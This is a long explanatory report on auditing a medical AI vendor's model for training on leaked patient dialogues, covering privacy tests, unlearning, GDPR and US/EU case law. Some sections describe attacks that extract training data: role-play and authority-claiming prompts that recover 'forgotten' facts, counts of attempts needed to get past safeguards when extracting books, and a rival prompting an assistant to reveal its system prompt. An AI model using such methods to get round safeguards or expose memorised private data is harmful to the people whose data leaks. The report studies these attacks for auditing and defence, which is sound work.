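Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for a group of records than for a single one. If D and D′ differ in n records instead of one, the factor e^ε becomes e^(nε), and δ also grows. At ε = 0.1, a test on one dialogue can identify at most 1.1% of members at an FPR of 1%. For 50 dialogues that the vendor either used together or didn't use at all, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148, so the guarantee no longer limits the test at that FPR. Differential privacy therefore doesn't rule out dataset inference, although the noise it adds to training may still hide the pooled signal.

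Huang and colleagues tried their audit on models trained with differential privacy at ε = 8. The HealthCareMagic dialogues used in training scored 0.544 and the independent ChatGPT conversations scored 0.396, on either side of the 0.5 threshold. For the court judgments, the corresponding scores were 0.620 and 0.401. Huang and colleagues conclude that current defences hide membership but not the overall character of a dataset. However, ε = 8 guarantees very little protection against membership tests, so ε = 1 would test that conclusion better.

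A canary in a single record would be almost useless against strong protection. With 1,000 possible markers and ε = 1, the real one would rank first at most 0.27% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. This limit would not apply to the invisible markers that Li and colleagues placed in 40 documents, but the hospital might need to mark more documents to overcome the noise.

Property inference can also work when differential privacy protects individual records. Raising the share of female patients from 50% to 60% in a set of 6,500 dialogues means changing 650 records, far more than the guarantee for one record covers.

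The value of ε affects behavioural tests the least. If the assistant has learned to favour the sponsor's drug, its answers will show that preference at any ε. The hospital's pharmacists can test for it with invented patients, so this part of the audit needs no real patient's data.

### Defences and their cost

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each training step, it caps the influence of every record and adds random noise to the combined update, both of which make it harder for the model to learn. Du and colleagues report that fine-tuning with DP-SGD on sensitive data can make a model less useful at reasonable privacy settings. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) adds that the loss of quality and the extra computation have discouraged wider use.

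Simpler measures don't provide this guarantee. A vendor can remove duplicate records, or leave random tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn whole passages word for word. It can also delete names, but attackers can often reconstruct them from the surrounding text. LoRA usually leaks less than full fine-tuning, but Segal and colleagues cite an attack on LoRA models with an AUC of about 0.77.

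Segal and colleagues propose a defence that combines the predictions of two fine-tuned models during text generation, so that text only one of them has memorised becomes less likely. A simple version takes the lower of the two probabilities for each possible token, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Segal and colleagues give an example with ten possible tokens. One model has memorised the next token and gives it a probability of 91%, and gives each of the others 1%. The second model gives all ten tokens 10%. The simple method still gives the memorised token 53%, because the first model gives every alternative so little probability. Segal and colleagues correct for this by first dividing each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which lowers the memorised token to 15%. Their full method also keeps only the most important effects of fine-tuning at each position, such as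 those on 20 tokens out of 32,000, and takes the rest from the base model.

They report no observable loss of quality and better protection against extraction than earlier methods of the same kind. But the vendor would have to run three models for every answer. The protection also depends on at least one of the two fine-tuned models being safe, so a dialogue that both had memorised could still leak. The defence would also make extraction less useful to the hospital as a source of evidence.

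### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. In September 2024, national data protection authorities had no common position on how this applies to AI models. That month, the Irish authority asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

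The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. National authorities have to decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether intentionally or not

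The assessment must consider all the means the vendor or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that an organisation claiming anonymity must support the claim with evidence. Slides by the EDPB secretariat (2025) list the attacks a model should resist, including membership inference, regurgitation of training text and data reconstruction.

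The hospital's tests could therefore affect the model's legal status. If the hospital extracted a real patient's letter, that would be strong evidence that the model isn't anonymous. Failing to extract one would be much weaker evidence of anonymity, because another prompt might succeed. A positive membership test matters more for some datasets than others. For the HIV clinic, membership alone suggests a diagnosis, while for a general hospital it may show only that someone once saw a doctor. A small ε would give the vendor a better argument for anonymity than any list of failed attacks, but the opinion doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

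The opinion also gives the hospital a reason to audit the model. When an organisation deploys another company's model that contains personal data, authorities should consider whether the organisation checked that the model wasn't developed unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It should be more detailed when the deployment carries greater risks, as deploying a medical assistant might.

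According to the EDPB, if the vendor trained the model unlawfully on personal data but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR wouldn't apply to running the model, as long as this involved no personal data. The earlier violation should then not make the hospital's use of the model unlawful. The vendor could still be responsible for the training, but strong privacy protection would make it harder to prove that the vendor had used the leaked dialogues.

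The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the IAPP, the Commission wanted to clarify the status of pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that September. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". (The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions.)

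Member states' governments have since rejected the new definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. According to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, the lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position also opposes changing it. The governments still have to negotiate the final text with the Parliament, and the GDPR changes were only plans in mid-November. The hospital should therefore keep treating coded dialogues as personal data, since it can link the codes back to its patients.

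### Checking that a vendor has deleted a record

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A vendor can easily delete a dialogue from a database, but removing its effect from a model is harder. The surest way is to retrain the model without the dialogue. Machine unlearning takes less computation and alters the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on that dialogue.

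Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that unlearning can look successful even when most of the information is still recoverable. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They used four unlearning methods to remove information about two of the authors, who accounted for 40 of the questions. In a standard test with ordinary questions, several of the models closely resembled one that had never trained on those two authors.

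Next, another language model wrote prompts to recover the facts and revised them when they failed. Some prompts used role play or claimed special authority, while others gave the start of a sentence for the model to complete. These attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning.

The exact figures are uncertain because an attack counted as successful if a judge model gave the answer a leakage score above 0.2, and people who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on only seven. The prompts can also give away part of the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that tests of unlearning often add information to the model, which makes it hard to tell what information it already contained. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that soft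 token attacks, another recovery method, are inadequate for such audits. The hospital should therefore try the same prompts on a similar model that never trained on the dialogue. If that model gives the supposedly deleted fact just as often, the hospital can't conclude from these prompts that the deletion failed.

Other experiments recovered supposedly forgotten information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering 97% of "forgotten" postcodes from a model's token scores. One of the unlearning methods it examined taught the model to give answers such as "I don't know" without removing the information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more information than direct questions.

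The language of the question can matter too. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used English text to remove facts from a Llama 3 model. The model then passed a test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. Gupta and colleagues measured only 2.95% leakage from ordinary questions in seven languages, including Hindi, but they used different unlearning methods and a different measure. The hospital should test every language its patients use.

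Both teams used invented facts, and real patients' data may behave differently. Lizzo and Heck also point out that testing cannot certify deletion. The hospital can show that a deletion failed by recovering a detail that only the deleted dialogue could have supplied. To confirm that a deletion succeeded, the hospital would need records showing that the vendor had retrained the model without the dialogue.

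### Handling patients' data during an audit

The GDPR also applies to the auditor. Storing a dialogue, testing it and recording the result count as processing personal data. The hospital needs a legal basis for this, and stricter conditions apply to health data. It already holds its own patients' dialogues lawfully, but it collected them to provide care, so before sending the first query it should establish that it may use them for an audit. It should not download other clinics' leaked records to test them.

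Submitting a dialogue to the vendor's interface also discloses it to the vendor. If the vendor was innocent, a dataset test with 1,000 dialogues in each group would give it 2,000 private dialogues it had never seen. Replacing names and dates would reduce the harm, but the hospital would have to do this the same way for both groups, and the changes might make the test less sensitive.

A trusted intermediary can avoid this problem. The vendor gives the model to an independent laboratory, and the hospital gives the laboratory the dialogues. The laboratory runs tests that both sides agreed on in advance and returns only the results, so the vendor never sees the dialogues and the hospital never sees the model's weights. If the vendor won't agree to this, the hospital should at least get a written commitment that the vendor won't store the queries or use them for training.

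The hospital's own comparison models need protection too. Blackbox Dataset Inference, for example, requires five open models fine-tuned on the leaked dialogues, and people could extract patients' data from those models as well. The hospital should keep them on secure machines and delete them when it no longer needs them.

Extraction carries a further risk because the hospital can't know in advance whose data will appear. It should store the output in an encrypted system that only a few people can access, and use software to search for matches so that staff read as little as possible. It should also set a stopping point, because once it has enough evidence of a leak, another hundred patients' details would add little. If the output contains what looks like a real letter from another clinic, the hospital should contact that clinic and keep only what it needs as evidence.

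Reports should give results for groups, not lists of flagged patients. Huang and colleagues used only public and synthetic datasets, and published how accurately personal details could be extracted overall, but not the details. Group results can still identify someone if the group is very small, for example if only one patient at a clinic has a rare disease. The hospital can combine small groups or add a little random noise to its counts. Noise with an average size of one would hardly affect a count of several hundred, and would give that count differential privacy with ε = 1.

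Patients may also ask the hospital to delete its audit copies of their dialogues. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data it needs for a legal claim, but this wouldn't justify keeping every dialogue the hospital tested.

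## Permission to test, trade secrets and the use of results in court

Even if the hospital handles its patients' data lawfully, it may not be allowed to run every test. The vendor's terms may forbid extraction, and the vendor may regard its training data and objective as trade secrets. Written permission from the vendor removes most of these obstacles. Without it, the hospital has to consider contract law, computer-misuse law and trade-secret law separately, and the answers vary by country.

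### Terms of use

Terms for commercial models commonly forbid reverse engineering, automated data extraction, attempts to bypass safeguards, and using a model's answers to train a competing model. Extraction is the test most likely to violate these terms, but some membership tests could as well. SPV-MIA, for example, trains its reference model on the audited model's own output. Asking the assistant several hundred medical questions carries much less risk, because the vendor sells it to answer such questions.

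If the vendor fine-tuned a closed model through another provider's interface, that provider's terms may also apply, and the vendor can't waive them. If the base model is open-weight and the hospital runs its own copy, only the model's licence governs what the hospital does with that copy.

A breach of contract is normally a civil matter. The vendor could claim damages, but it is more likely to close the account, which would end the audit. The hospital should therefore save its prompts, the answers and the model's version number as it goes.

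### Computer-misuse law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by looking up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

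Collecting public data can breach a contract even if it doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, an appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public data probably didn't violate the Act. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

A 2013 European Union directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise access that infringes a security measure. Its recitals add that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. National laws can go further.

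A hospital that sends unusual prompts through its own account is therefore in a fairly strong legal position. Its position would be weaker if it used a false identity, evaded a block on its account or defeated a filter. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which sells an AI assistant for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, for breach of contract, computer misuse and theft of trade secrets. It accused Pathway of using someone else's medical credentials to get access and prompting the assistant to reveal its system prompt.

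### Trade secrets

A vendor's training data, reward program and system prompt can be trade secrets if their secrecy gives them commercial value and the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect it. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper means of acquiring a secret. It does count breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, so a vendor could argue that a contract clause against reverse engineering created such a duty.

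The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to observe, study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. If the product is in their possession, they must also have no valid duty, such as one created by a contract, to limit what they learn. So an extraction test could be lawful for a buyer whose contract doesn't mention reverse engineering but unlawful for one that has agreed not to do it.

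The amount of data extracted also matters. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a bot had collected more than 40 million insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a US appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation of the database. By the same reasoning, a hospital can more easily defend extracting 50 dialogues to document a leak than extracting enough to train a competing assistant.

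US and EU law both protect some disclosures of wrongdoing. US law gives individuals immunity if they confidentially reveal a trade secret to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The EU directive protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Publishing the vendor's entire dataset would be hard to justify under either rule.

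The hospital may also have its own trade-secret claim. Private dialogues can have commercial value as training data, and the vendor doesn't gain rights to a secret in someone else's records merely by training on them. Under the EU directive, using a secret is unlawful if the user knew, or should have known, that it came from someone disclosing it unlawfully. A vendor that bought the dialogues from a broker might therefore have to explain what checks it made.

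### Safe harbours and audit clauses

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protections for people who test models in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow responsible disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts for doing the research. The second promise matters because closing an account can stop a study without any lawsuit.

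Existing protection is narrower. In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't prevent civil suits, and a test for biased drug advice may not count as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing access controls. It found that the difficulties researchers described came mainly from sources other than the ban, such as providers' control over accounts.

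A buyer can get much firmer protection by negotiating an audit clause before it signs the contract. The hospital's clause could provide that:

- the vendor permits membership tests, extraction and further training, and has obtained any permission it needs from the provider of the base model
- the vendor supplies log-probabilities, control of the raw prompt and the exact version of the base model
- the vendor keeps the training data, settings and any reward program for as long as the hospital uses the assistant, and for an agreed period afterwards
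- an independent laboratory may inspect these materials and repeat the fine-tuning if a test crosses a threshold that both sides chose in advance
- the hospital keeps the results confidential but may give them to regulators, courts and people whose data it finds.

The vendor should also give the hospital a hash of each training file when it delivers the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The hashes would reveal practically nothing about the dialogues, but if the vendor later gave the laboratory a cleaned version of those files, the codes would not match. The laboratory could not use the hashes to detect a file that the vendor had left off the list from the start.

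### What extracted text can prove

Suppose the hospital has permission to test the assistant, and the assistant reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a leaked dialogue. That is strong evidence that the passage was in some model's training data, but a legal claim usually needs more. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with images, warns against treating evidence that a work was in a dataset as evidence of reproduction or lack of permission. The vendor may have had a licence, or a broker may have deceived it.

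The passage could also have come from the base model. Prompting the base model is not always enough to check this, because fine-tuning can make a model reveal text it memorised earlier. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) discusses research that used fine-tuning to extract word-for-word passages from copyrighted books. If the leaked dialogues were on the public web when the base model was trained, the hospital should also prompt a copy of the base model fine-tuned on unrelated medical dialogues. If that copy also produces the passage, the passage need not have come from the vendor's data.

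Retrieval is another possible source. Many assistants look up documents and place them in the prompt before answering. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) notes that text copied from a retrieved document looks identical to text reproduced from the model's weights. The hospital should ask the vendor to switch off retrieval during the tests, or at least provide a log of the documents the assistant retrieved.

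The hospital probably has stronger claims in confidentiality, data protection and trade secrets than in copyright. Many of the doctors' replies are too short and routine to be clearly original, and patients wrote the other half of each dialogue. But courts have examined extracted text most closely in copyright cases, where the central dispute is whether a model contains a copy of what it has memorised.

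### Is a memorised work in the model?

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorised training data is inside the model in a very real sense. Whether it appears in the output also depends on the rest of the system. A developer can add a filter that blocks it from reaching users, but the data would still be in the weights.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a criticism of a German ruling, takes the contrary view. It describes a saved model as a huge matrix of weights that nobody can open and read like a song or a news article. On this view, developers copy the training texts when they collect them, but the finished model is only a statistical representation of patterns in those texts.

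In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will take a practical approach and find a copy of a particular work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They call this outcome "unsatisfying as a policy matter" but think it is the most likely one under current law. Cooper is an author of both works, and their positions are compatible because the first concerns what a model holds and the second predicts when a court will treat that as a copy.

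Under the practical test, the number and kind of attempts would matter. The passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B produces about one time in seven would be an easy case, but the web texts that Hayes and colleagues studied would not be, because even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A hospital that extracts text should record every attempt, including the failures, because a court may want to know how hard the text was to get.

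### How much of a book comes out

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured how much of a book four commercial systems would reproduce, using only their text output. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025. Their score is the share of the book that appears in the output in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

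| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Rijo reports that recovering the book cost $2.44 with Gemini and $8.16 with Grok, and that extracting a book from Claude cost between $55 and $135.

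These are the best results for one extremely popular book, and Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most runs recovered no more than 10% of the book. But they recovered almost all of two of the books from Claude. These results are weak evidence about whether private dialogues that appeared once in a fine-tuning set can be recovered. They show, though, that a safeguard can hide memorised text from ordinary users without removing it from the model.

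### Rulings in Germany and Britain

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case that GEMA, a German music collecting society, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the two main findings were that the weights reproduced the lyrics because the model had memorised them, and that output containing fragments of the lyrics infringed copyright again.

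The EU's text and data mining exception allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the Munich court accepted that the exception can cover training but held that it does not cover memorisation. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* notes that this is a first-instance judgment under appeal, which limits its authority.

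The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a company that generates music with AI. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work even though it discards some detail. The court also heard research on extracting training data. It found that Suno had infringed copyright by training the model, storing the songs in it and offering it to the public, and through the model's output.

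The court also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's restrictions on downloading. A vendor that trained on leaked medical records would have a similar problem with the text-mining exception, whether or not its model had memorised them.

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, when it held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

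The disagreement could affect the hospital as a user. If it ran the assistant on its own servers in Germany and the model counted as a copy of someone's work, the hospital might be making or keeping an unlawful copy itself. It should ask the vendor to agree in the contract to cover such claims.

### The first case at the EU's highest court

The EU Court of Justice has not yet decided a case on generative AI. The first to reach it is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about answers from the Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026) advised the judges on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, and considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

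The publisher's main example shows how weak a chatbot's answer can be as evidence of training. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, although the article mentioned no pool. The user's question had already supplied the subject, the singer and the website.

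Szpunar's provisional view is that the text-mining exception generally permits training. Szpunar thinks the chatbot's answers may infringe if the system gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if an answer follows an article so closely that readers no longer need the original. The Court doesn't have to follow this advice. At an earlier hearing, a judge asked Google about the risk of a model memorising text. Hong reports for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer could not completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced these articles.

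### *New York Times v OpenAI*

US courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy, according to Lemley and Cooper. Two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, found that copying books to train a model was fair use, a US exception that can permit copying without a licence. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued had not shown in either case that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In a third case, the court found no fair use when a company trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material, mainly because the tool was a market substitute.

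*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In a filing two months later, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) notes that OpenAI disputes that this was a normal or permitted use of the product. OpenAI's objections didn't end the case, and Lemley and Cooper cite a 2025 ruling that allowed claims about the models' outputs to proceed.

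By September 2026, both sides had measured how often the models reproduced articles. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million user conversations, or about one in 830,000. The plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates in these conversations. They also sent more than 250 million prompts to the models, including versions the public could not use. These prompts produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, on average less than 4.4% of each work.

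The user conversations show how often people receive copied articles in practice, while the special prompts come closer to measuring what the models have memorised. The hospital could report both kinds of figure about its assistant. A patient is unlikely to send 10,000 strange prompts, so a low rate in ordinary use is relevant to the risk, but it would not refute the hospital's complaint that the vendor used stolen dialogues.

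Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that they were still waiting for a decision on 2 November 2026. The US government has supported OpenAI's argument that training is fair use.

### Membership tests as evidence

No court appears to have ruled on whether a membership test is admissible as evidence that a developer used a particular text. The closest example is a dispute in San Francisco over an expert who believes that a model memorised authors' styles and works. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that the expert relied on another language model for the testing, and that in August the authors asked the judge not to exclude the expert.

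Lawyers have used less formal versions of the same argument for years. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *ChatGPT language model litigation* describes a 2023 complaint in which authors argued that ChatGPT could summarise their books only if OpenAI had trained on them. That inference is weak for a well-known book, because a model can learn the plot from other sources.

US federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. They can consider, among other factors, whether others have tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. Membership tests are weak on all three in this setting. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. Ertan and colleagues found that the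 scores largely reflect features of the wording and the dataset. A canary would be easier to defend because its false positive rate has a known limit.

Some scholars want courts to look mainly at what a model produces. "How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content" recommends requiring plaintiffs to prove memorisation by showing an infringing output. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) similarly urges researchers to measure copyright-relevant harm in outputs. Such a rule makes sense for copyright, where the complaint is often that a model reproduces protected text, but it would be a poor rule for stolen medical records, because the misuse happened even if the model never repeats them.

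### Getting to the training data through a lawsuit

An outside test may be most useful for getting access to better evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. A plaintiff normally has to make plausible allegations before discovery, which is difficult when the developer keeps its data secret. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* (Morgante, 2025) describes this problem after a judge dismissed a claim by a group of authors.

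Courts have let other cases proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that authors could proceed because they had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained a model on a dataset that included their books. In a case against Databricks, the judge dismissed the authors' claim but let them amend it with evidence from discovery. The amended claim survived in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Copyright Infringement Suit Proceeds in California District Court* describes an image case in which plausible evidence from a third party was enough for the claim to proceed, even without a list of every work used.

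The hospital could make its allegations plausible with a dataset test, a few close matches from extraction and proof of when the leak occurred. This evidence does not have to settle the case at this stage. If the judge finds the allegations plausible, the hospital's lawyers could ask the vendor to search its training data for the dialogues' reference numbers, which would be far more conclusive than further prompting.

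Courts can protect trade secrets in litigation by restricting who sees them. In 2024, for example, OpenAI agreed to let authors' representatives inspect training data on a secure computer without internet access. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also lets judges limit access to documents and hearings. In intellectual-property cases, EU courts can order the other side to produce specified evidence once the claimant has presented the evidence it can reasonably obtain.

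Before the hospital reveals the details of its tests, it should send the vendor a letter asking it to preserve its data. In the US, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and the letter makes it harder for the vendor to say that it deleted the files routinely.

### What disclosure laws require of a small vendor

Some laws require developers to publish information even when no one has sued them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A company that modifies someone else's model usually doesn't count as a provider, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines it becomes one if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

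The vendor in the example would be far below that limit. Suppose it made three passes over 10,000 dialogues of 500 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in all. If the original developer had trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning would have used about a millionth as much computing power. The original developer might have to publish a summary, but the summary wouldn't cover the vendor's dialogues.

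California's training-data law, AB 2013, is more useful here. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of any size that offer generative AI to the public in California, including those that substantially modify an existing system through fine-tuning. The developer must publish a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information and when the data was collected.

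An assistant for patients would probably fall under the law if the vendor offered it in California. One used only by a hospital's medical staff might not, because the law does not count them as members of the public. The summary wouldn't let the hospital inspect any records, but it would commit the vendor to a public account that the hospital could compare with its test results. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to give up valuable trade secrets.

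Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The requirement would not apply to a small company that fine-tunes medical assistants.

| Route | What the hospital could learn | Does it reach a small fine-tuning vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit clause | Whatever the contract provides, including a laboratory's inspection of the data | Yes, if the vendor agrees |
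| Court-ordered inspection | Whether particular records are in the training data | Yes, but usually only after a plausible claim |
| EU public summary | The general make-up of a model's training data | Rarely, because most fine-tuning uses too little computing power |
| California's AB 2013 | The sources and general nature of the datasets | Yes, if it offers the system to the public in California |
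| Illinois audits from 2028 | Little about the vendor's own data | No |

Under the GDPR, European patients can also ask the vendor whether it holds their personal data and where it got the data. This applies to vendors of any size, but a vendor that has removed the names may reply that it can't identify the person asking.
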